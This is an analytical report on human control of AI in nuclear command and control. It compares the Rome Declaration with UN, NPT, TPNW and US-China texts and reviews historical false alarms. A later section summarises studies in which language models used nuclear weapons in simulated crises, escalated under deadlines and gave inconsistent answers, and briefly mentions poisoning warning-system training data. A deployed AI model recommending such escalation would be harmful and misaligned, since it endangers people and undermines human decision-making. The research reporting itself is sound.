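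Support for some version of the language was unusually broad. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, list the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, and Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea as supporters. South Korea, an American ally, had abstained when the General Assembly demanded human control over entire command systems, so it may have found a narrower sentence easier to support. Cambodia argued that nobody can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system, which is very close to the rule that participants in Rome adopted two months later.

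Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary. It may not have wanted other states to set a standard for judging its forces, which would fit its earlier objections to terms such as "meaningful human control". This is likelier than the explanation that Russia saw no point in promising what it already did. Its national report had already affirmed the decisive role of people, but a government that merely found the promise redundant would lose little by agreeing to it.

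It is less certain that Russia was the only opponent. Rauf (2026) writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* that Russia alone opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. Sethi and Samudra blame the nuclear-armed states as a group and conclude that these states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. The public record supports Rauf's account better, because Sethi and Samudra name no second objector and the United States, Britain and France had repeated their own pledge at the UN the previous autumn. However, Viet worked out the third revision while the plenary sessions were closed, so another government could have objected privately and let Russia take the blame. None of these accounts mentions a nuclear-weapon state that tried to keep the sentence.

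Viet also weakened a passage on measures that affect how much control a leader has in practice. In the second revision, he urged the nuclear-weapon states to agree on steps such as keeping their forces at the "lowest feasible levels of alert". The unverified comparison also lists procedures to give leaders more time to decide. In the third revision, he asked these states only to "explore voluntary measures" and added that no single measure suits everyone. Elbahtimy expected this to disappoint Switzerland and other middle powers, which had pressed for firmer commitments throughout the conference.

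The conference was the third in a row to end without a final document. The last efforts failed because of disagreement over Iran's nuclear programme, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept the fourth revision and blamed Iran. Viet told reporters, without blaming anyone, that he had not put the text up for a decision because he knew there was no consensus.

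The dispute over Iran did not affect the sentence on human control. Rauf writes that the sentence was deleted in the final version, but Elbahtimy compared the texts when the third revision appeared and found that it was already gone. If the conference had succeeded, it would therefore have produced only a call to discuss the risks and benefits of new technologies. The promises that the United States and Russia made in their national reports still stand, but each government wrote its own and can interpret it as it likes. The next review conference is due in 2031.

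### The conference on the ban treaty

In New York in May, France told the other delegations that it could not accept even a brief reference to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) in the final document. The parties to that treaty held their first review conference at UN headquarters from 30 November to 4 December. Xolisa Mabhongo, a South African ambassador, presided, according to *TPNW First Review Conference* by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

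On the last day, the parties adopted a declaration. They warned that AI and other new technologies "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons" when used in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems", according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. They also called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure that their weapons are under human control, in the agency's paraphrase.

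As paraphrased, the call is broader than the Lima affirmation because it covers the weapons themselves as well as the decision to fire them. The warning also mentions early-warning systems. The agency's account does not include a definition of human control or any mention of how much time a leader should have. The headline's reference to "all weapons" is misleading, because the call is about nuclear weapons, not drones or other conventional arms.

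The 75 states that have ratified the treaty support the declaration. Another 26 states that have signed but not ratified the treaty attended, as did 46 observers, for a total of nearly 150, but attending did not mean endorsing the text. In May, Rauf put the number of treaty parties at 99, which probably includes states that had only signed. On either count, fewer states support the declaration than the 118 that voted for resolution 80/23.

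All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, so none of them accepted the wording. They could hardly have endorsed the declaration as a whole, even if they agreed with everything in its passage on AI. In the declaration, the parties challenge the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), and they call an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons "imperative".

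The parties have no nuclear weapons, so their call requires no change from them. ICAN's president, Melissa Parke, argued that the conference had still influenced nuclear-armed states, citing a new British inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and a French law that expanded compensation for victims. Both moves came within about a week of the conference, and Parke said the two governments knew the subject was a conference priority. Even if she is right, the influence was on how states treat the victims of past tests, which is much easier to change than how they command their forces.

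At a forum held by the campaign group ICAN on 29 November, Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that fast AI could leave leaders less time to think and to calm a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). He also acknowledged that AI could process large amounts of data quickly, give governments a better picture of events and identify threats more accurately. Several governments had complained that resolution 80/23 left out such benefits. Fausto's remarks do not commit Mexico to a new draft, but they suggest that its diplomats could accept one that mentioned the benefits.

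### Military AI summits and the American declaration

Diplomats have included the pledge on nuclear weapons in general texts on military AI, dropped it and then brought it back. The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The summit's closing "call to action" did not single out nuclear weapons. But the United States published the first version of its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy there, which repeated the 2022 pledge almost word for word.

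The State Department omitted that sentence from the final version, which Bruun and colleagues date to 9 November 2023. Under that version, states should still use military AI within a responsible human chain of command. This would presumably cover nuclear forces, but it is far less specific than the omitted sentence. Britain and France were among the dozens of states that endorsed the final version, but China and Russia did not. Endorsing it did not commit any nuclear-armed state to anything specific about nuclear weapons.

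Human control remained the Biden administration's policy after the deletion. The administration wanted as many governments as possible to join the declaration, and most of those it was trying to recruit had no nuclear weapons and so could not carry out the promise. Some may also have worried that they would seem to accept nuclear use as long as a person was in charge. Either concern would explain the deletion, though this is a guess.

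The full promise reappeared in the Blueprint for Action, issued at the second summit in Seoul in September 2024. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan were among the roughly 60 states that endorsed it, but China, Russia and India did not. Pakistan's support was the main gain, because the other three had made the same pledge two years earlier. The endorsing states set up no way to check compliance.

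The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026, when Spain hosted it in A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document, including Britain and France but not the United States or China. Even a document that repeated the Seoul promise in full would have had less weight without the United States, which had helped to write the original. The American refusal was consistent with US votes at the UN two months earlier against the resolutions on military AI and on nuclear command. The Trump administration still restated its own policy of human control to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that spring.

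UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked all nine nuclear-armed states for a simpler promise, that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He made the request in a June 2025 report on military AI, according to Bruun and colleagues. Like the Lima affirmation, the promise covers only the decision.

The same report notes a worry that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could fragment the work. The record on nuclear weapons gives that worry some support. The United States and Pakistan both endorsed the broad promise in Seoul, but the United States then voted against resolution 80/23 and Pakistan abstained. Both governments had reasons related to the resolution's wording or scope, but a state with several texts to choose from can always find fault with the one under discussion.

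The United States, Russia and China have not jointly accepted any sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but they have accepted a related principle in a common text. In 2019, participants in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which also work by consensus, agreed that people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems because accountability cannot pass to a machine. All the nuclear-armed states except North Korea belong to the convention under which the talks take place. However, the talks concern conventional weapons, and responsibility is a weaker requirement than control.

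## Where does the declaration go further than governments, and where does it ask for less?

The Rome Declaration calls for a treaty, fail-safe reviews and slower launch postures, none of which appears in the main government texts on AI and nuclear weapons. But the treaty it proposes would cover fewer systems than UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, and it does not ask governments to publish their rules on human control. Its sentence about launch decisions adds little to what the American and Chinese presidents already affirmed in Lima.

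The comparison is slightly unfair to governments, because a government that makes a promise has to run its forces accordingly or at least risk embarrassment. The laureates command no weapons, so they can ask for more without taking on that obligation or risk.

The table compares the Rome Declaration with the Lima affirmation, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), and resolution 80/23. The 2022 paper, by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, includes their pledge as one of nine points on risk reduction. Several of the other points are also relevant here.

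| | Rome Declaration (2026) | Lima affirmation (2024) | Three-power paper (2022) | Resolution 80/23 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the launch chain | Final decision; treaty on command, control and launch systems | Decision to use nuclear weapons | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions | All command, control and communications systems |
| States addressed | Nuclear-armed states in general; no list of treaty members | United States, China | United States, Britain, France | All states; "nuclear-weapon States" for published policies |
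| Legal form | Private appeal for a binding treaty | Separate summaries of one meeting | Conference working paper | Non-binding resolution |
| Checks on human control | None | None | None | Voluntary reports |
| Published policy on human control | No request to governments | None | General openness about nuclear doctrine | Yes |
| Fail-safe reviews | Yes, against unauthorised control or manipulation by AI | None | None, but a promise of "persistent positive control" | None |
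| Cyber restraint | No cyber operations against nuclear command | None | None | Intrusion listed as a risk |
| Decision time | Extend it; lower alert levels; move away from launch on warning | None | "Sufficient time", as existing practice | Concern about shorter response times |
| Disarmament | Negotiations on elimination within a set time | None | Elimination once conditions allow | Elimination as the goal, with no new talks |

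### The new demands

The declaration's clearest addition is its proposal for a treaty. None of the three government texts proposes binding law on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly came closest, with its call for "other appropriate measures". The Western powers said in 2022 that they wanted formal arms control treaties that are "reciprocal and verifiable", but they meant treaties that limit weapons. Nikita Gryazin, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), also singles out the treaty as the point where the declaration goes beyond existing risk-reduction measures. Gryazin thinks governments should not wait for it and could begin with voluntary exchanges about their national principles for human control. The Assembly had already requested something close to this in resolution 80/23.

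The participants did not ask for verification of the treaty, although they asked for verification of both nuclear disarmament and a slowdown in AI development. Governments left the same gap. The Western powers want to be able to verify cuts in arsenals but offered no way to check their own pledge on human control. At the session that produced resolution 80/23, the Assembly also created a group of 21 experts on disarmament verification, who are due to start meeting in January 2027. Their draft programme in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes warheads, nuclear material and delivery vehicles, but not the software in command systems.

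The Rome Declaration's request for fail-safe reviews is only partly new. The Biden administration had already promised an independent review of American nuclear systems, as Congress had directed. In September 2025 the European Leadership Network (2025) urged the United States, Britain and France to promote fail-safe work, perhaps through a joint working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. The declaration adds a focus on AI and extends the request to every nuclear state.

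The scope of such a review is debatable. Gryazin wants states to test whether their safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use still work as they introduce AI, whether responsibility stays clear and whether people can override automated processes. States would repeat the reviews as the technology changed. The declaration's narrower wording would let a government look for intruders and ignore the chance of its own officers trusting a faulty program.

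### Old demands with a new reason

Disarmament diplomats were asking for lower alert levels before AI became part of the debate. In the same session as resolution 80/23, 147 states voted for a resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons. One of its many requests is that nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons at the "lowest possible alert levels", and its operative paragraphs do not mention AI. The United States abstained, but according to the United Nations transcript, its delegate attributed this to "policy differences" over passages on subjects such as gender and sustainable development. The Pentagon's refusal in 2022 to lower alert levels further is therefore much better evidence of American views on them than the abstention is.

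The three Western powers have accepted the aim of giving leaders time. In the 2022 paper, they said they continued to institute procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis", and they presented these procedures as evidence of responsible conduct. The Rome participants do not think current arrangements achieve this aim, and they want governments to change how their forces operate.

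The participants also gave the old demand a new reason, though only indirectly. Their requests on alert levels, decision time and launch on warning come under the sixth principle, on disarmament, which does not mention AI. But in the preamble, which introduces all six principles, they warn that AI in nuclear systems leaves little time for human judgement. The request for more time therefore seems better read as part of their response to AI than as a familiar disarmament programme attached to a declaration about AI. The General Assembly expressed the same worry in the preamble to resolution 80/23 but did not ask states to lengthen decision time.

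Pugwash reports that discussion of AI in nuclear command at the laureates' 2025 meeting in Chicago had already included calls for more human control, longer decision time and two-person rules, under which one person cannot act without another's agreement. The Rome Declaration does not mention two-person rules. According to Gryazin, the Chicago declaration also had more specific proposals on human control and decision time than the Rome text.

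The participants in Rome asked states to refrain from cyber operations against one another's nuclear command systems. None of the three government texts includes such a request. Cyber restraint also has precedents, since Gryazin lists the protection of nuclear command systems among the measures that states have developed over decades of nuclear diplomacy, along with hotlines, notice of missile launches and advance warning of major exercises. In resolution 80/23, the Assembly listed "intrusion" among the technical weaknesses of AI, which treats it as a problem for the system's owner. In Lima, Biden complained about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, but the White House readout records no agreement on attacks against nuclear systems.

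The declaration's oldest demand is for negotiations to abolish nuclear weapons. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have had a duty to negotiate disarmament for more than half a century. The participants went beyond the government texts by asking for an agreed timetable and by endorsing the norms of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States said that they did not support that treaty or consider it effective, and that it did not contribute to customary international law. A Western government could therefore favour a treaty on AI but still be unable to endorse the whole declaration.

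### Where the declaration asks for less

The launch rule covers very little of the launch chain, and it may be weaker than the Lima affirmation in one respect. Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human *control* over the decision, while the Rome Declaration says only that a machine should not make it. A president who simply approved the software's first choice would satisfy the Rome rule but might not be in control of the decision. The Rome rule is broader, though, because it applies to every nuclear-armed state, not just two.

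The 2022 pledge covers the warnings that reach a leader and the execution of an order. The participants could have borrowed that wording, which the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan had all endorsed in Seoul. Instead, they left human control over the rest of the chain to the treaty. Governments could start fail-safe reviews or lower alert levels without a treaty, but they would have to negotiate one to get a wider rule on human control. In resolution 80/23, by contrast, the Assembly demanded human control over the systems immediately, although it could not compel anyone to comply.

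The treaty would also cover less technology than resolution 80/23. It concerns "artificial intelligence", whereas the Assembly's demand also applies to systems without AI. If governments adopted the definition that Mennesson and Harjani use, AI would include only systems trained on large datasets. The treaty would then not cover a rule-based machine that ranked strike options, however little control people had over it. The Rome launch rule would not cover the machine either, because it would leave the final decision to a person.

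The declaration also omits the Assembly's request for published policies. The participants asked AI developers to publish the principles that guide their models, but did not ask the governments that might put those models into nuclear command to publish their rules on human control.

This omission is hard to justify by saying that the request would be unrealistic. In 2022 the three Western powers committed to transparency about nuclear policy and doctrine and encouraged other states to do the same. Publishing a general policy on human control would extend that commitment only modestly and would be much easier to accept than a treaty.

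### "Reckless integration" or "human control and oversight"

The participants proposed a ban on "reckless integration", which would let a government use AI unless someone showed that the use was reckless. Under the Assembly's resolution 80/23, governments should keep human control and oversight even when the software is reliable and the risk seems small. But a state could still use AI throughout its nuclear command, as long as people stayed in charge.

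"Reckless" has at least two plausible meanings here. In many legal systems, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. If the treaty used the word in that sense, the test would be how carefully a state had introduced the software. A military that had tested a program for years, trained its crews and kept a backup could argue that it had not been reckless, even if the program now produced recommendations to the president on when to launch.

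The other meaning of "reckless" follows from the treaty's stated purpose of maintaining meaningful human control. Integration would then be reckless if it took that control away, even if the software worked well and had been carefully tested. This seems closer to what the participants intended, because the warning in their preamble fits the idea that technically sound software can still leave a leader no real choice. Governments that wanted to keep their options open would probably prefer the legal meaning.

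On the purpose-based reading, the treaty would cover fewer systems than resolution 80/23 but require more control over them, since the Assembly did not require control to be "meaningful". Neither the declaration nor the resolution is therefore stricter in every respect. The resolution might be more demanding for a government with an automated radar network, and the treaty for one that gives its leader a few minutes to approve a computer's advice.

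Interpretations differ on the scope of resolution 80/23. Michael Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, summarised it as a call for humans to exercise "ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons". That reading would make it barely wider than the Lima affirmation. Mennesson and Harjani read it as a demand for control over the systems themselves. The wording supports them, since the first paragraph names "command, control and communications systems" and does not mention the decision to use the weapons. Klare's summary is closer to the second paragraph, where the Assembly says that AI systems should not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

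### Four imagined systems

The table applies the texts to four invented systems. "Conflicts" means that a government would be acting against the wording, not that it would be breaking the law.

| Imagined system | Rome Declaration | Lima affirmation | 2022 pledge | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches by itself | Conflicts | Conflicts | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Recommends launch to a leader with minutes to decide | Launch rule allows it; treaty disputed | Probably allows it | Disputed | Disputed |
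| Classifies radar tracks | Launch rule allows it; treaty probably does too | Allows it | Allows it under human control | Allows it under human control and oversight |
| Routes messages | Launch rule allows it; treaty might not apply | Allows it | Allows it under human control, if "critical" | Allows it under human control and oversight |

All four texts rule out a machine that detects an attack, decides to retaliate and fires the missiles. It is harder to tell whether they rule out a machine that a president switches on during a crisis, set to fire if it detects nuclear explosions and nobody in the capital answers. The government could argue that the president made the decision and the machine only carried it out.

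That argument has some force against the Lima affirmation, which did not specify when a human must decide. It is weaker against the Rome rule, because the machine makes the last determination, which is whether the conditions for a launch exist. Still, the participants did not define "final decision", so someone could argue that the president's order was final. The 2022 pledge is clearer because it also requires human control and involvement in execution. Resolution 80/23 also seems to rule the machine out, because a president who has been killed can no longer control or oversee it.

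A small change to the design would satisfy the Rome rule. If the machine passed its finding to a duty officer who then chose whether to fire, as in the Soviet Perimeter system, a human would make the final decision.

None of the four texts clearly forbids software that tells a president a missile attack is real and ranks a large retaliatory strike as the top option, with six minutes left to choose. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, warned the assembly about this kind of system. He described a leader under time pressure receiving a menu of strikes "devised by algorithms". He proposed that states should not use AI to select nuclear targets at all, but the declaration does not include that prohibition.

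The Rome launch rule permits the system because the president makes the choice. Whether the treaty would ban it depends on what "reckless" means. A well-tested system could stay if the word refers to carelessness, but if it refers to the loss of meaningful control, giving the president six minutes to decide would be hard to defend. The participants also propose changing the posture of the forces to give the president more time, which might make the same software acceptable.

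The Lima affirmation probably permits the system too. Gryazin argues that human control should at least mean that leaders know when an assessment comes from AI, can question its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A president with six minutes to decide might not meet that standard. But the standard is Gryazin's proposal for how to apply the affirmation, and Biden and Xi did not agree to it.

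Under the 2022 pledge, the answer depends on what happens before the recommendation reaches the president. If officers check the warning and can reject or change the software's list, people have some control over how it informs the decision. If the list goes straight to the president, the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the pledge, because a recommendation to launch is surely "critical" to informing the decision. The short deadline also fits poorly with the promise of "sufficient time" in the same paper, although the three powers never said how much time that is.

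The dispute over resolution 80/23 is about the word "initiate". A program that recommends a launch without anyone asking has arguably initiated a decision, even if the president makes it, while one that drafts options only when an officer requests them probably has not. The Assembly's demand for human control and oversight of the system would apply in either case, but the resolution sets no minimum time for exercising them.

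Software that classifies radar tracks decides whether an object is a missile, a satellite or a piece of debris. Neither the Lima affirmation nor the Rome launch rule covers it. The Rome treaty would cover it only if the drafters counted early warning as part of "command" or "control" and considered the software reckless. That seems unlikely for software whose output an officer can check against another sensor.

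The 2022 pledge applies if the classification is critical to informing a decision, as a report of an incoming missile would be. Its requirements are less clear when the software classifies an object as harmless. If officers see only the tracks it flags, no human is involved in discarding the rest. This could be serious, since Mennesson and Harjani warn that an adversary could corrupt training data to make a system ignore specific threats. The pledge arguably requires someone to review at least a sample of the discarded tracks, though the three governments have not said so.

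Resolution 80/23 probably covers the classifier. The resolution does not mention early warning, but Mennesson and Harjani include "situational awareness" in nuclear command, control and communications, which would cover radars. However, when the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons met in December 2026, they listed early-warning systems separately from command, control and communications. A government that wanted to exclude its radars from resolution 80/23 could cite that list, although the usual, broader meaning of the term would count against that reading.

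The last system routes messages, choosing which transmitter or network carries a coded order when some links are jammed or damaged. It doesn't advise the president or write the order. A failure could still be disastrous if, for example, the software delivered a launch order but lost the message cancelling it.

Resolution 80/23 is the only text that plainly covers this software, because it names communications. Technicians could satisfy the resolution by setting the rules, monitoring the network and taking over when necessary. The Rome treaty leaves communications off its list. Its supporters could argue from the treaty's purpose that "control" includes any system carrying a launch order, but that is not the most natural reading of the words.

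The 2022 pledge is the hardest to apply. Carrying the order is part of executing the decision, so on a strict reading a person would have to be involved every time the software chose a route. That would defeat the purpose of automatic routing, which is to find a working link faster than a person can. The three governments would presumably answer that choosing a route is not "critical" as long as the crews can authenticate the order. That answer is reasonable for orders that arrive, but it does not address the case where an order is cancelled and the cancellation never reaches the crew.

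## Is a human final decision enough to keep control?

People, mostly duty officers, stopped the false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 before any American president or Soviet leader had to decide whether to retaliate. A promise to keep only the final decision in human hands would not oblige a government to keep people in those earlier roles. In the Rome Declaration's preamble, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly also blames AI for leaving little time for human judgement. That claim is harder to support, because leaders had only minutes to decide long before AI was an issue.

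### The false alarms

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, an assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A warning system had indicated a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. The call made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that a radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

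On 9 November NORAD's screens showed a mass attack because someone had accidentally fed simulated data into the live warning computers. American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the president's emergency command plane took off, according to Kimball (2019).

The best-documented alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines, while other staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's display began to show submarine-launched ones. A faulty chip was randomly replacing zeros with twos in NORAD's messages to the other centres.

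Within minutes, every command post had concluded that the data was wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different centres were seeing different attacks. The officers could tell because they had separate sources to compare. Software that merges all the sensors into one picture, as NORAD's Pathfinder does, could prevent that comparison unless officers can still see the original data.

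Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data to be false. But in 1985 the GAO, Congress's audit office, told a congressional committee that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true, because nobody was about to fire a missile, but crews were starting their engines. They were doing so because of a fault in a 46-cent chip, and a nervous adversary might have noticed.

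In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to advise his superiors and told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected off clouds rather than rocket engines. Petrov's reasoning was sensible but not foolproof, since an attacker could begin with a few missiles.

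His superiors might easily have believed the machine. Soviet leaders thought the United States was seeking superiority, possibly so it could strike first, according to a 1990 report by a presidential intelligence board quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

These episodes were a small part of American warning officers' work. In the 18 months to June 1980, the officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and equipment changes, and 147 about detections that might have been threats to North America. Only four cases went to a higher-level conference, which brought in more senior officers. None reached the final level, which would have included the president.

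### Would people doubt an AI?

The officers of 1980 were willing to doubt their machines. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested whether future officers would also be willing to doubt AI. In May 2025 they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to classify ten pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds the researchers then gave the cadets advice, which was sometimes wrong, and attributed it to either an AI or a human analyst. The cadets could keep or change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

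When the AI was wrong about one of the easier pictures, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. Their training may explain the difference, though the experiment cannot prove it.

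Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials suggests that it includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to reject. But people can make mistakes by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to the same researchers, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

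The error rate of cadets looking at pictures is weak evidence of the error rate in a nuclear crisis. The cadets faced no consequences, and most had to judge only whether a wing or tail matched a guide. A president would be under far greater pressure and would probably have less practice at questioning software. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could also flood leaders with information in a crisis and worsen their existing blind spots.

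More accurate software might not solve the problem. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Warning officers in 1980 dealt with false indications every day and expected them. If AI removed nearly all of these, their successors might be less ready to doubt any that remained.

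### Language models in simulated crises

No government has announced that it uses a language model in its launch chain, but such models could help draft the options that a leader sees. Researchers have therefore tested them in fictional crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider et al., 2024) found that all five models tested escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models chose from 27 predefined actions over 14 simulated days.

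In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, they announced an intention and then chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in almost every game. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. A model chose it deliberately in one of them, and in the other two, the game's random "accidents" made a nuclear move more extreme than the model had intended.

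Time pressure made a large difference to one model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the difference. Even so, a model that seemed cautious in a test without a deadline might give a president very different advice in a crisis.

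The largest study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. It tested eight models on 76 crises, each with five possible responses ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The models hardly ever chose nuclear use, but threatened it much more often. When asked the same question five times, they gave the same answer every time for only 43% of prompts. In about a quarter of cases, one model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. A leader who saw only one of those answers would not know that another run might have recommended a different choice.

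Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, showed that a prompt's wording can greatly affect how often a model launches nuclear weapons. The models advised a country that could destroy a non-nuclear opponent without risk of retaliation. When that country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93%.

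| Study | Models | Number of runs | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical use in 95% of games; all-out war in three games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, from American and Chinese developers | About 380,000 answers, including other nuclear topics | Use in under 2% of crisis answers; threat or use in 8% to 23%, depending on the model |
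| Touchent | Nine, from six developers | 30 for each model, scenario and language | 0% to 100% |

The rates vary so widely mainly because the games differ. Touchent made launching the winning move every time. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a smaller exercise in which AI players avoided war in two versions of a border crisis. They launched nuclear strikes only in the third, where the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to know whether the goal or the model caused the escalation.

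These figures do not measure how likely a real command system is to start a nuclear war. The games had no warning officers comparing sensors and no president who could call the other side. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results do not show whether the models are more aggressive than people. The researchers also tested particular model versions, and developers have since released newer ones.

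*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that wargames can expose failures but cannot serve as a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. By that standard, the low rate of nuclear use in the largest study does not justify trusting a model to advise on a launch. The inconsistent answers are a good reason to withhold that trust, at least until the model's developers have tested the complete system with the people who would use it.

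### Could AI give leaders more time?

Better software might have ended some past false alarms sooner. A program could have noticed almost at once that the displays in June 1980 did not match. NORAD's remedy included software that checked whether outgoing messages matched the data behind them. A better catalogue of objects in orbit might have identified the falling rocket body of October 1979. The November 1979 alarm is a harder case, because the false data was meant to look like an attack.

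*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* points out that AI can also take in more information than people can and process it faster. In *AI in the nuclear fight?*, Peters (2026) argues that AI could help officials understand how a crisis might escalate, but insists that responsible governments cannot leave the decision to a computer. The case for decision support is serious, because if software helps officers recognise a false alarm, keeping it out of the warning system could make an accidental war more likely.

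But once a missile has been launched, faster analysis can add only a few minutes. American warning officers have about three minutes to assess an alert, so even an instant assessment would give the president at most about three more minutes. AI might gain hours by spotting preparations for an attack before any launch. However, an exercise can look much like preparations for war, and a leader who thought an attack was coming might be tempted to strike first.

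Filtering has limits too. In 1979 and 1980, officers had to assess possibly threatening detections at a rate of about 98 a year. A filter that correctly dismissed 99% of them would still let through about one false alarm a year. A stricter filter would let through fewer false alarms but would be more likely to miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem", and AI could reduce the problem without eliminating it.

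On 13 July 2026, the day before the laureates' assembly opened, Pugwash discussed these questions in Rome with 20 specialists from computer science, physics, law, geopolitics and industry. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports a range of views rather than a consensus. The specialists saw uses for AI in analysing satellite images, identifying possible nuclear tests and supplementing inspections, but they warned that better surveillance could expose a rival's forces and increase the pressure to act quickly.

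The specialists thought that checking AI output could use up any time the AI saved. A person who formally approves a recommendation might have only "nominal" control if software selected the information and framed the options. In their view, leaders need independent assessments and the time and authority to reject the software's recommendation.

Some of the workshop's practical suggestions address the weaknesses of June 1980, when NORAD could not see what its own equipment was sending to the other command posts. They include stronger authentication of information, limits on unannounced software updates, and systems that let operators see and manage failures. The participants also worried that AI companies often know little about nuclear weapons and that governments don't understand commercial AI well enough.

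### What the final-decision rule leaves out

The workshop report still supports early agreement that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, even if nobody can yet verify compliance. This is reasonable because the rule would forbid a machine from launching on a false alarm by itself and would keep a person as the last safeguard.

The history of false alarms suggests that a human final decision should not be the main safeguard. If, in June 1980, the warning system had sent its false report of an attack straight to President Carter, a human would still have made the final decision, but Carter would have had only minutes to make it and nobody to explain that the sensors had detected nothing.

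A promise that covers the warning stage, as the Western pledge of 2022 does, is therefore worth considerably more, provided that the officers have independent data and the authority to call an alarm false. It would not solve the shortage of time, which comes mainly from the speed of missiles and from plans to launch before incoming missiles land. Governments could give their leaders longer to decide by changing those plans, whether or not they use AI.

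## Could a treaty against reckless AI integration be written and enforced?

Diplomats could write a treaty that bans a few specific uses of AI in nuclear command, but they have no good way to check whether a government obeys it. They would also have to persuade the major powers to negotiate. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva failed to start negotiations even on autonomous conventional weapons, after Russia rejected the word "negotiate".

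### Writing the ban

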